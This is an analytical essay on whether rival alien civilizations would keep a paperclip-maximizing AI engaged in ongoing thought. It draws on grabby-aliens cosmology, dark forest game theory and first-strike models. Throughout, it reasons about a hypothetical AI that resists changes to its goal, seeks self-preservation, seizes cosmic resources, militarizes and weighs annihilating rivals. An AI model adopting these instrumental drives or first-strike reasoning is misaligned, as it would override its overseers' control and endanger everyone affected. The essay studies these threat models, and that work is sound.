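# Would Rival Expanding Civilizations Keep a Single-Goal AI Thinking?

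## The claim and how to test it

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about what a very capable machine would do with a goal that most people find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, the makers of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, have somehow left it with paperclips as its top goal. It converts the Earth into factories, then more and more of space, and it fights any attempt to change that goal.

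A maximizer is any agent that values only the total amount of one thing and acts to make that total as large as possible. It may have broad abilities despite its narrow goal. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention of the paperclip maximizer, on a mailing list. Many people now say "squiggle" because Yudkowsky has explained that he meant a goal that arises by accident inside the machine, while "paperclip" suggests an order that somebody gave it. Neither the origin of the goal nor the object matters for the question of rivals.

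Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only as means and drops when they no longer serve the final goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could still want only to make paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would pursue them. One is staying in existence. Another is keeping the final goal unchanged, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them.

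Matter and energy are useful in the same way. No number of paperclips is enough for a maximizer, so every star it can reach is worth having. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop.

But intelligence is only a means to the maximizer's goal. If at some point more thinking would yield no more paperclips, the maximizer has every reason to stop thinking and turn its computers into paperclips too. Bostrom notes that an agent may even delete part of its own goal system if storing that part takes too many resources given the chance of ever using it. The same reasoning would apply to research capacity the maximizer no longer uses. So by default, we would expect a period of highly intelligent activity followed by a much longer one with no thinking at all.

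### The claim, and who argues for it

The claim that rivals would keep the maximizer thinking is a reply to that picture. A rival is an expanding civilization or AI of independent origin that could take or destroy what the maximizer holds. The strongest form of the argument is roughly as follows. The maximizer can never be certain that it is alone. It could lose everything it has made or could still make if a stronger rival turns up, so even a small chance of that justifies precautions. The rival may be inventive, so a fixed set of precautions will not be enough. The universe is too big to search completely, so the maximizer can never stop preparing. It therefore has to keep working on strategy, weapons research and science for as long as it has paperclips to lose.

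People care about this claim because it affects how bad a future controlled by such an AI would be. If the claim holds, that future might contain much intelligence alongside the paperclips. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a paperclip-making world would be "surprisingly rich" even without aliens, since it would need mining, energy, space travel and a lot of coordination. He points out that evolution selected only for replication, yet produced human culture as a side effect.

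The forum user DataPacRat put the question of value more bluntly in a 2013 thread, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, asking readers to choose between a universe with one sapient paperclip-making AI and a universe with no life or minds. One commenter thought the AI could do tolerably well on theories that value satisfied desires, or scientific and technical achievement. Others judged its life not worth living, or doubted that anyone would be "there" to live it. The claim about rivals concerns only thought, which does not guarantee experience. Another commenter remarked that such an AI might not prepare much for adversaries, because the universe looks very empty.

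Nobody seems to have defended the whole claim at length. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* lists about forty forum posts, only one of which mentions extraterrestrials in its title. The argument has to be put together from points that different authors made for other purposes.

The military part of the claim comes from Turchin and Denkenberger. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* adds militarization to five drives that Bostrom expects of almost any advanced AI: self-preservation, protection of its goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. An AI that means to exist for a long time, or whose goal has no bounds in space or time, will want power over its "actual and possible rivals" and whatever instruments that power requires. The paper defines militarization broadly, as creating the means to kill an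 opponent or change its will without negotiating, along with the accompanying strategic postures. An AI with an unbounded goal would have to colonize the visible universe at close to the speed of light. It might put off its final goal until it held a large part of the universe, and Turchin and Denkenberger warn that it could end up fighting until the end of time with nothing settled.

They also argue that the fighting would take intelligence, because strategic planning might matter more than weapons. They add that the winners of many past wars broke the rules of earlier ones, so an AI would need very general abilities to plan well.

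This is a real argument for permanent preparation, but it applies only partly to space. Nearly all of the chapter concerns a struggle for the Earth against the AI's makers, nation states and competing AI projects. Alien AI appears only in half a sentence, as a hypothetical enemy. According to the chapter, the strength of the drive depends on how many rivals there are and how fast the first AI pulls ahead of them. The chapter also argues that even an AI with quite different goals would have to turn itself into a military maximizer, but only until it won or lost. The argument would be much weaker for an AI that had won its planet and saw no rivals in space.

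Von Wendt (2023), in *Prediction*, comes closest to the whole claim. He argues that a squiggle maximizer should put its resources into becoming more intelligent first, and into making squiggles only after a very long time. Greater intelligence might help it find far better technology, perhaps even a way around the speed of light, and if it starts on squiggles too early, it risks losing to a rival that kept improving. It should stop improving itself only when more intelligence would lower its chance of making the maximum number of squiggles in the time left, which he thinks could be millions or even billions of years away. He assumes that intelligence has no absolute limit and that the AI can never be completely certain that no other superintelligence exists.

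A commenter on the post objected that an AI with a simple goal would fairly soon research everything that matters to it and then just follow a routine. The reply was that a rival might still exist, and until the AI can rule that out with certainty, more intelligence adds some expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability).

That answer seems too quick. Any chance of a dangerous rival gives further thinking some expected benefit, but thinking also uses resources. As an invented example, suppose the chance that such a rival is still out there is one in a million, and that another round of thinking would save one percent of the maximizer's territory if the rival came. The expected benefit of that round is one part in a hundred million of the territory. If the round uses more than that, the maximizer does better to make paperclips, even though it is still not certain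 of being alone. Its choice depends on the size of the remaining risk and how far another round of thinking would reduce it.

Becoming more intelligent takes matter and energy, and it also carries risks for the AI. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including those that its own self-improvement would produce. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue that an AI that builds a smarter copy of itself faces the same control problem that humans faced with the first AI. So a maximizer might prefer to stay somewhat less intelligent than it could be, at least until it had solved that problem.

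The strategic part of the claim comes from Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality* (2025), where it supports a larger argument that humans probably live in a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer. They argue that a maximizer would simulate many evolved species on their way to building AI, to learn what sorts of superintelligence it will meet. This would help it decide how many resources to put into military capacity, avoid destructive conflicts and find trades. Their follow-up letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* (2025), suggests that it could also use the simulated minds to rehearse diplomacy and to look for flaws in its plans before real adversaries find them.

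One can reject the simulation thesis and still accept the premise that a maximizer would study its possible rivals. But some of the ways Miller and Turchin say they could be wrong also count against the premise. Intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe may be expanding in such a way, that the maximizer calculates it will almost certainly meet no one. Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another. A commenter added that engineers simulate cars without simulating molecules, so a much simpler model, perhaps with no conscious beings in it, might be enough to predict what kind of AI a species would build.

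### What the maximizer would be doing

Vigilance is all the work that a maximizer does because of possible rivals, and there are at least three kinds. Strategic vigilance means modelling rivals and bargaining with them, as in Miller and Turchin's simulations. Military vigilance means building sensors and weapons. Scientific vigilance means finding out what weapons are possible, so that no rival can arrive with one that the maximizer has never thought of. A maximizer could do a lot of one kind and little of another. It might build a huge number of weapons while doing very little thinking, or do a great deal of physics before building any.

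Vigilance in this sense excludes policing the maximizer's own machinery. Arun imagines parts of that machinery going rogue, as cells turn cancerous, and surviving wherever removing them would use more resources than tolerating them. Policing them might also keep some minds busy, but they are not rivals because they lack an independent origin.

"It would keep thinking" can also mean three different things:

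- The share of its resources that the maximizer spends on thought.
- The absolute amount of thought.
- How long the thinking lasts.

People easily confuse these questions, and the answers can differ enormously. In the invented figures, a round of thinking was worth one part in a hundred million of the territory. If the territory is a billion galaxies, that share comes to ten galaxies. The maximizer would not be mainly a thinking thing, but its universe would probably still contain much intelligence, since ten galaxies of computers would dwarf anything in human history. Duration is a separate question. One small computer that runs for a trillion years satisfies "it never stops thinking" fairly literally, but hardly anybody who hopes for a future full of intelligence would be pleased with it. A maximizer that put all its resources into research for the first million years and then shut the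 research down would think for only a millionth as long, yet it would do vastly more thinking in total.

Von Wendt's argument is mostly about share and describes a long early period. Miller and Turchin's argument requires only a large amount. The claim that a maximizer could *never* stop is about duration and is the hardest to establish.

### Five conditions

For the strong claim to be true, all of the following have to hold.

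1. The maximizer meets rivals, or at least keeps facing a real chance of meeting them. The economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast and prevent new ones from arising in their territory, is one attempt to estimate this.
2. The rivals can do serious harm. If holding territory costs much less than taking it, even a hostile neighbour may not be much of a danger.
3. Guarding is worth its cost. The maximizer counts that cost in paperclips it does not make, plus whatever risk it runs by keeping powerful minds around.
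4. Guarding needs open-ended thought, meaning general reasoning that can produce plans or discoveries not laid down in advance. The alternative is a stored routine, a fixed program that carries out a task without forming new ideas.
5. The need never ends.

Each of these five steps is plausible on its own. But if each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The 80% is again invented, and the steps are not really independent, since a rival that can do terrible harm also makes guarding more worthwhile. The result is therefore only an illustration of how quickly a chain of plausible steps gets weaker, not an estimate.

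The same kind of vigilance also has to meet all the conditions at the same time. Weapons research clearly needs open-ended thought, but it might run out of things to discover. A line of sensors might have to stand forever, but perhaps a stored routine can run it. Combining the need for thought in the first case with the permanence of the second would not show that the thinking is permanent.

How much a failure matters depends on whether we measure how long the thinking lasts or how much of it there is. If the need to think ends after ten billion years, the claim about duration is false, but the amount of thought up to then could still be immense. If nobody can harm the maximizer, this argument gives it no reason to think at all.

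Suppose two maximizers share a border. Each could wreck the other's nearest galaxies, so each has good reason to keep detectors and weapons there. The danger is permanent, because neither will ever want anything except its own product. But both have already discovered every weapon that physics allows, and have worked out and stored the best response to every move the other could make. Both stay armed forever, but a fixed program watches the detectors, and neither side has thought of anything new for a billion years.

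## Whether and when rivals would meet

Nobody has observed another civilization, so any estimate of when a maximizer would meet a rival must rest on indirect evidence. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give a detailed estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They start from two observations, that humans seem to exist early in the history of the universe and that the sky looks empty, and ask what kind of universe would make both unsurprising.

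In one model, "grabby" civilizations by definition all expand at the same speed, visibly change the territory they hold, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. None can start inside territory that another already holds. All other civilizations are "quiet". These may be far more common, but they matter much less as rivals because they hold little territory and block nobody's expansion.

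### Hard steps and early humans

The model builds on an idea the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Dead matter must go through a series of steps in a fixed order to become a civilization, and each step happens at random after some average wait. A step is easy if its average wait is much shorter than the time the planet stays habitable, and hard if it is much longer. With even a few hard steps, nearly every planet runs out of time. The small chance that a planet succeeds within a time T grows as T^n, where n is the number of hard steps, because the chance of each hard step is roughly proportional to the time available and the n chances multiply. Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance of success if there is one hard step, and makes it 64 times as large if there are six.

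Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s. A human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell, and the risk rises as a power of age.

We can estimate n because the mathematics implies that, on the rare planets that succeed, every hard step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is. The time left at the end has the same average length, which is about the whole habitable period divided by n + 1. For Earth that period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives an estimate of 12.5 hard steps. About 1.1 billion years remain before complex life becomes impossible here, which gives an estimate of 3.9. Two numbers from one planet are weak evidence, so Hanson and colleagues take six as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. They also argue that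 a power law holds, at least roughly, for whole galaxies with their changing mix of planets.

If n, the number of hard steps, is near six, humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some of the smallest, the red dwarfs, will last around two thousand times as long. A planet around one of those has far more time for hard steps, and under the power law this makes advanced life far more likely to appear there. With six hard steps, and planets that can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today's date falls within the earliest 1% of dates at which advanced life should appear. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, it falls within the earliest 11%.

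Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's apparent earliness with a deadline. If expanding, or "grabby", civilizations will soon fill the universe, new civilizations can evolve only before then. The trillions of later years when red dwarfs will still be shining don't count, because those stars will already be occupied. Humans then arrive at a fairly ordinary time among the civilizations that evolve before the deadline.

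This is the argument's only positive evidence for grabby civilizations. The obvious alternative explanation is that planets around red dwarfs are bad places for life, because of stellar flares, lost atmospheres, or tides that keep one side always facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow something like Earth's path. Ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of these problems, and they seem to be common. But if planets around red dwarfs are unsuitable for life, that would resolve much of the puzzle and remove much of the reason to expect rivals.

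### Fitting the model

The model has three free parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fit each to a different piece of evidence:

- The power n comes from the timing of events in Earth's history, as above.
- The timescale k sets how common grabby civilizations are: the chance that one has started in a given place by time t is (t/k)^n, unless another has got there first. The evidence for k is today's date. Hanson and colleagues assume that humans have some chance of starting a grabby civilization within about ten million years, and that our date is equally likely to have any rank among the dates at which such civilizations start. That fixes their frequency to within a factor of about two.
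- The expansion speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible as huge patches, much larger than the full moon, and we see none.

According to the results, roughly one galaxy in a million gives rise to a grabby civilization. These civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light and already hold a third to a half of the universe (the paper's abstract gives 40–50%). Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies if civilizations that meet stop and keep what they have. A grabby civilization that started from Earth would meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

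Most of the galaxies in these counts are small, so the counts make each civilization's share sound larger than it is. The Milky Way has as many stars as about a thousand of these galaxies, so each civilization would hold the equivalent of somewhere between 100 and 30,000 Milky Ways (arithmetic).

The time to the first meeting varies widely even when the parameters are fixed. With n at 6 and expansion at half light speed, the middle half of cases falls between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years after the start. With n at 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed, it falls between 0.19 and 0.88 billion years. In the earliest 1% of cases, the first meeting comes within 19 million years in the slower scenario and 6 million in the faster one.

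Two simplifications affect these times in different directions. The model treats the growth of the universe as a simple power law, which Hanson and colleagues say understates the effective value of n by about a factor of three. A larger n would make meetings happen sooner. The power law for the appearance of life fits worst if humans are among the very first grabby civilizations, so Hanson and colleagues warn that the long waits and the largest territories are less trustworthy.

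The maximizer should expect to be alone in the Milky Way. We should expect even one other civilization in the galaxy's past only if fewer than about one quiet civilization in ten thousand ever turns grabby. Rivals in this model are therefore very far away, and the maximizer would hold a great many galaxies before it reached a rival.

### Why the sky can look empty

It seems odd that others could hold nearly half the universe without our seeing any of them. The explanation is a selection effect. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light years from here and expands at 0.9 of light speed. Its light reaches us after a billion years and its frontier after 1.11 billion. Only during the 110 million years in between could anyone here look up and see it from outside. Before that there is nothing to see, and afterwards its machines are here and nobody new can evolve. At half light speed the same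 window lasts a full billion years. (These figures are simple arithmetic and ignore the growth of space.)

An empty sky is therefore evidence that grabby civilizations expand quickly. In Hanson and colleagues' scenario at half light speed, at least three quarters of new grabby civilizations can see another one when they start. We can't see any, so either we are unusual or they expand faster than that. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the empty sky particularly badly.

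The sky could also look empty for other reasons. Grabby civilizations may change their territory too subtly for us to have noticed, in which case they could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might look for the faint circular edges of their territory. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that conspicuous species tend to die out or that prudent ones stay discreet. It is also possible that no other civilizations exist.

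### Olson's expanding domains

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already been modelling the same process for some years. In Olson (2015), *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, expanding domains behave like bubbles in a liquid starting to boil. They appear at random places, grow as spheres, and run into each other until they fill all of space. The share of space still empty at time t is exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′), where f is the rate at which expanders appear per unit volume, and V is the volume that an expander which started at t′ has filled by time t. The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a given point, and the exponential gives the chance that none does. If the average is one, 37% of space is still empty.

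Olson also includes a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to the matter there. In one deliberately extreme scenario, the probes travel at 0.94 of light speed and the delay is 800 million years. The universe is then 98.8% full today, but an observer could see any of the filled regions from only 2.5% of the remaining empty space. With probes at half light speed and a delay of 100 million years, 88% of the universe is full, and an observer could see that from almost anywhere.

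Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, works through 81 scenarios that vary the expansion speed, the history of when life can appear, and how late humans are compared with similar civilizations. If civilizations expand at 10% of light speed, we should see between 35 and 2,600 of them. At 90%, the expected number is below one in every scenario and 0.013 in the most pessimistic. A typical appearance rate in these scenarios works out to about one expanding civilization per billion years within a sphere five billion light years in radius, which contains perhaps a hundred million large galaxies.

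Olson and Hanson largely agree about what a universe with expanders would look like, but only Hanson's model gives a reason to think expanders exist. Olson assumes that a planet has to produce intelligence between 4.5 and 6 billion years after it forms, which excludes intelligence that arises later around long-lived red dwarfs. Without expanders, his baseline average date for a civilization like ours is 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang. We arrived at 13.75 billion, so our date needs no special explanation. His figures limit how common expanders can be if they exist, and he accepts that there may be none.

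Olson (2017) argues in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that the border between two domains should be thin. Self-reproducing spacecraft can fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to cross to the next one, so two civilizations would rarely arrive in the same galaxy at about the same time. The border is a plane halfway between them if both started at the same moment, and it curves around the later one if they didn't.

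High speeds favour whoever started first. If a young civilization sees one rival and sets out at once, and both can reach the same top speed, a higher top speed increases the latecomer's final territory up to a point and then reduces it, because a faster rival has covered more of the distance between them by the time it is seen. If the latecomer sees two rivals, it may be trapped, with a border in every direction. This happens above roughly three quarters of light speed when the rivals appear three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart. A maximizer that is not trapped would keep spreading in its open directions until the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

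Olson's 2017 paper assumes that civilizations neither fight nor share. Olson's 2015 paper assumes that every expander has reached the limits of technology before it sets out, so no later arrival retakes territory with better machines. If that is right, much of the case for permanent weapons research fails before any rival appears. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether neighbours would fight or keep a peaceful border.

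### Objections from anthropic reasoning

Both models treat humanity as a kind of random draw. They follow the self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. The main alternative, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers in your situation. The choice between these anthropic assumptions, or rules for reasoning from one's own existence, matters a great deal here.

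Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended the grabby model, starting from a broad spread of possible values for each parameter. Under the self-indication rule, he found that one should be almost certain that many grabby civilizations lie within the region that light leaving Earth could ever reach. Under self-sampling, he found that one should be about 85% confident that there are none. The self-sampling result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, even though they rely on something close to that rule themselves. But the 85% again depends heavily on red dwarfs. By Cook's analysis, anyone certain that planets around such long-lived stars can support advanced life should instead expect grabby civilizations in that region.

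He doubts the deadline argument because a deadline removes only part of the puzzle. If the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill it at 20 billion, a planet around a long-lived star has up to 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, that planet is 729 (3^6) times as likely as Earth to produce one. We would still have to explain why we live around a fairly short-lived star. Cook found that the deadline does make humans look more typical, but only in a small part of the range of parameters, and usually too weakly to outweigh the advantage of long-lived stars.

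After Hanson replied, Cook agreed that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps is a reason to expect many hard steps, and called his own starting assumption naive for ignoring it. He still thinks it was a mistake for the original reasoning to use both the time Earth has left and humanity's place among all civilizations as evidence.

Neither side seems to have clearly won this exchange. The chance of ever meeting a rival could reasonably be put near certainty or fairly low, depending on a dispute in philosophy and on how habitable planets around red dwarfs are. The estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years applies only if grabby civilizations exist roughly as the model describes. Cook works out two universes as illustrations, and the median wait before Earth could even see a grabby civilization is 1.5 billion years in one and 20 billion in the other.

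Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that Hanson's reasoning also leads to a false conclusion. Hanson reasons that if observers around red dwarfs were common, we would probably be among them, and since we are not, something must prevent them. But grabby civilizations that fill the universe should contain vastly more observers than planets like ours ever did. By the same logic, we should expect to be grabby aliens, and we aren't.

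One possible solution is to compare ourselves only with observers who evolved on their own planet, which seems to be what Hanson has in mind. Barta objects that we could just as easily narrow the group to observers around yellow suns, and then nothing would need explaining. This objection has some merit, but Hanson and colleagues are trying to estimate when civilizations start, so comparing dates of origin is at least a natural choice.

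Another possible answer is that grabby civilizations contain hardly any observers. Barta considers automated engineering projects, and aliens that function without being conscious, but finds such answers unappealing. Even a very sparse population, spread over so much territory, would outnumber us. A near absence of observers seems less strange if the expanders are maximizers. A paperclip maximizer has no use for a population, and if it stops thinking early, its territory may contain almost nobody for almost all of its history. So if Barta's argument works, it would be slight evidence that whatever fills the universe contains few minds, which would count against the hope that rivalry keeps such an AI thinking on a grand scale. This inference depends on whether a thinking machine counts as an observer.

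### Whether a maximizer counts as grabby

An AI that replaced its makers and spread through space would be a grabby civilization in Hanson's sense. The definition depends only on behaviour, not on life or thought. It requires a civilization to visibly change the space it occupies, and turning galaxies into paperclips should be visible enough to qualify.

Olson writes that one possible cause of cosmic expansion is an accident in which a self-improving AI with a primitive goal finds no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. He adds that such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe, even if most alien species had no interest in expanding. Some of the maximizer's rivals might therefore be maximizers too.

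The AI has the same place and date of origin as its makers. Hanson and colleagues allow up to ten million years between a civilization's birth and the start of its expansion, so it hardly matters whether humans or their AI begin expanding, or in which millennium. An AI that destroyed its makers and stayed on one planet would count as quiet.

### How much warning each side gets

Suppose two civilizations start expanding at the same moment, one billion light years apart, in a space that does not grow. That distance is realistic if the model is, because at the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, territories of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies would put neighbours very roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. The figures below are distances divided by speeds and are not taken from a source.

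At half light speed, each frontier covers its half of the distance in a billion years, and the two frontiers then meet. The first light from each civilization's expansion leaves at the start and closes on the other's advancing frontier at a combined one and a half times the speed of light, so it arrives after 667 million years. Each civilization's expansion is therefore visible from the other's frontier about 333 million years before the frontiers meet.

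If two civilizations start a distance D apart and expand at speed v, their frontiers meet after a time D/(2v), and each frontier first sees the other civilization at D/(c + v), where c is the speed of light. The difference between these times is the warning each side gets, and it shrinks toward zero as v approaches c. Hanson and colleagues use the same geometry in their simulations.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Frontiers meet after (million years) | First sight after (million years) | Warning (million years) | Last useful message leaves home after (million years) |
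|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 667 | 333 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 667 | 571 | 95 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 556 | 526 | 29 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 505 | 503 | 2.5 | 5 |

The last column gives the latest time a message could leave the home planet and still reach the border before the two frontiers meet there. At 0.9 of light speed, a discovery made at home must be sent within 56 million years of launch to be useful at the first meeting. Anything discovered there in the following 500 million years arrives too late. The other civilization becomes visible from home only after a billion years, about 444 million years after the frontiers meet.

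The frontier can't get help from much of its own territory either. If it expands at 0.9 of light speed and sends the news back at once, advice can reach it before the meeting only from places within about 1.5 million light years behind it. The civilization already stretches back nearly half a billion light years. At half light speed, advice can come from as far as 83 million light years behind.

These figures are the most favourable, because they assume that the expansion is visible as soon as it begins. Olson's delay between the arrival of probes and any visible change shortens the warning. If the delay is 10 million years, as in his 81 scenarios, the warning at 0.9 of light speed drops from 29 to 24 million years. If it is 100 million years, the frontiers meet before either side has seen any sign of the other.

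A head start for the rival makes little difference to the warning time. If both civilizations expand at 0.9 of light speed and the rival sets out 100 million years earlier, the maximizer's frontier gets 32 million years of warning instead of 29 million. The maximizer does lose territory, because the border moves about 45 million light years towards its home. The expansion of space would lengthen all these times by around 7% per billion years at the present rate, and would keep sufficiently distant civilizations apart forever.

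At 0.9 of light speed, about 95% of the time between launch and meeting passes before the maximizer can know that this particular rival exists. At half light speed, the share is two thirds. During that period the maximizer has to decide how many weapons to place along each part of its frontier, which kinds of attack to prepare for, and whether its machines should open with threats or offers, using only general reasoning about what rivals might be like. It can postpone only what the machines near the frontier can work out and build for themselves after the first sighting. They would have plenty of time to think, since twenty-nine million years is roughly a hundred times as long as our species has existed, but they would be limited to the matter and knowledge already close by.

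## Whether contact leads to a strike, hiding or a deal

When a maximizer's frontier machines first detect a rival, they can attack it, try to hide from it, or offer it a deal. The best-known argument is that they should hide for as long as possible and attack first when they can't. It comes from a novel, but several scholars have defended versions of it.

### The dark forest

In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagines a science of how civilizations treat one another, based on two axioms. The first, as quoted in Fiction Unbound's article *The Dark Forest*, is "Survival is the primary need of civilization." The second is that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

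Two further ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, turn this competition into a reason to kill. In the chain of suspicion, a civilization can't tell whether a stranger is peaceful, or whether a peaceful stranger believes that the civilization is peaceful too, and so on without end. Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* gives this as the main obstacle to an agreement. In a technological explosion, a neighbour that is harmless now may leap ahead during the centuries needed to reach it. Liu compares each civilization to a hunter creeping through a dark forest and shooting whatever he finds. This "dark forest" hypothesis would also explain why we haven't detected other civilizations.

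The axiom about growth describes a maximizer better than it describes any society we know of, because a maximizer can always use more matter. The axiom about survival fits less well, because a maximizer values survival only as a means to more paperclips. Its goal would not conflict with that of an alien AI that made exactly the same object. But Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, expects instrumental convergence among alien civilizations too, so the difference may be small in practice.

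*Dark Forest Theory*, an attempt to derive Liu's conclusion formally, argues that the axioms alone imply at most some pressure toward conflict, not that anyone should attack. If the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, each can keep the peace by threatening to resume fighting after any breach. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The threat works only if the victim of the first breach survives to carry it out, so a great deal depends on whether a single strike can destroy a civilization.

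### The Hobbesian trap

In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would both prefer peace attack each other out of fear. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that contact between civilizations could be one. They question whether aliens could decode our messages, as people who want to send them usually assume, because words get their meaning from how speakers use them in a context. A traveller can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do, but two civilizations that only exchange signals have no shared context. Neither can reassure the other, so fear pushes both toward the "risk-dominant" choice, which is the safer one for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

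An invented example shows how this works. The numbers are the maximizer's payoffs, and the rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer refrains | 100 | 0 |
| Maximizer strikes | 90 | 40 |

Peace and war are both stable here, because attacking a peaceful rival brings 90 instead of 100, and holding back against an attacker brings 0 instead of 40. If the maximizer thinks the rival is equally likely to strike or refrain, it expects 50 from refraining and 65 from striking, so it strikes. It should refrain only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will too.

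The language problem is probably less serious for two maximizers at a border than for humans sending radio messages. Expanding at 0.9 of light speed, they would have about 29 million years between first seeing each other and meeting, and could then watch each other at close range indefinitely. A maximizer could even propose a border without language by stopping its expansion there.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) suggests a different way to avoid a strike. If we saw one civilization nearby, we should infer that there are many more unseen. Something may therefore be preventing attacks, and if both sides draw this conclusion, neither has much reason to fear the other. In the invented game, that could raise their confidence in each other above 80%. The argument seems to work best in a crowded galaxy. In Hanson's model, however, neighbours are hundreds of millions of light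 years apart, and a maximizer's first border may also be its neighbour's first.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, model the problem in a computer simulation. Two civilizations develop technology at different speeds, and the stronger can destroy the weaker if it is within range. Attacks arrive instantly, and the two sides can't talk. Being destroyed counts as a loss of 1, and attacking carries a penalty that the experimenters can vary. In the most relevant experiments, a strong civilization suspects that a weaker one will overtake it.

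When attacking carried no penalty, the strong civilization always attacked. When the penalty was 0.1, its choice depended on how it modelled the weak one. If it assumed the weak civilization acted at random, it was more likely to attack the surer it was of being overtaken. If it modelled the weak civilization as a reasoner that also disliked attacking, it never attacked, because such a civilization would gain nothing from an attack even after overtaking it. But once it thought there was a 50% chance that the other could attack without penalty, it attacked up to about 23% of the time. The margin of error was nearly 25 percentage points, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

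Kuusela and Roy treat the penalty for attacking as mostly moral, since they assume that weapons take few resources to build. Their simulation depends only on the size of the penalty, not its source. A maximizer with no moral objection to destroying anyone should therefore still behave like the mildly moral civilizations if it expected an attack to lose it a tenth of everything at stake. Without an expected loss, it would seem to belong with the civilizations that always attack. The simulation also gives some support to the idea that rivals make thinking worthwhile, because modeling the other side more carefully removed a reason for war.

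In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) applies the dark forest to AI. He argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be superintelligent machines, and that such a machine would attack us. In one of his game trees, an alien civilization has discovered Earth. If it strikes, it destroys Earth and gets a positive payoff for removing a possible threat. If it waits, it gets nothing when Earth is peaceful and loses everything when Earth strikes, so striking is better in both cases.

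But the result follows from the tree's assumptions that a strike can't fail, bring retaliation or use resources, and that there is nothing to gain from cooperation. Under those assumptions, even a one in a trillion chance of a later attack would justify killing the neighbours. Naudé accepts that the reasoning may project human habits onto machines, and he cites a suggestion that superintelligences might collaborate or avoid each other. He also argues that civilizations have to colonize space before others take the resources, which fits badly with the advice to hide, since a civilization that fills a galaxy is easy to detect.

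### When a first strike pays

A simple rule puts the missing parts back. Let S be everything the maximizer has at stake, q the chance that the rival will later destroy it if the maximizer holds fire, f the chance that a strike fails and the rival destroys it in return, and c the cost of the strike itself. The maximizer should strike only if

qS > fS + c.

The figures in these two examples are invented. If q is 1% and f is 5%, waiting loses 1% of the stake on average and striking loses 5%, before counting the weapons, so the maximizer should wait. If q is 10%, f is 1% and the strike uses up 1% of the stake, waiting loses 10% on average and striking loses 2%, so the maximizer should strike.

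A civilization with billions of years ahead of it has reason to avoid provoking a neighbour as well as reason to eliminate any risk from it, though people often argue only the second. Having more to lose only makes the resources needed for weapons matter less in the decision.

A long future does affect q. Korhonen (2013) recalls in *MAD with aliens?* that in 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real threat. The reasoning was that any war with some chance of happening would eventually happen, and that a later war would be worse. For a maximizer that plans over billions of years, the same reasoning would push q toward 1, and almost any strike would then look worthwhile.

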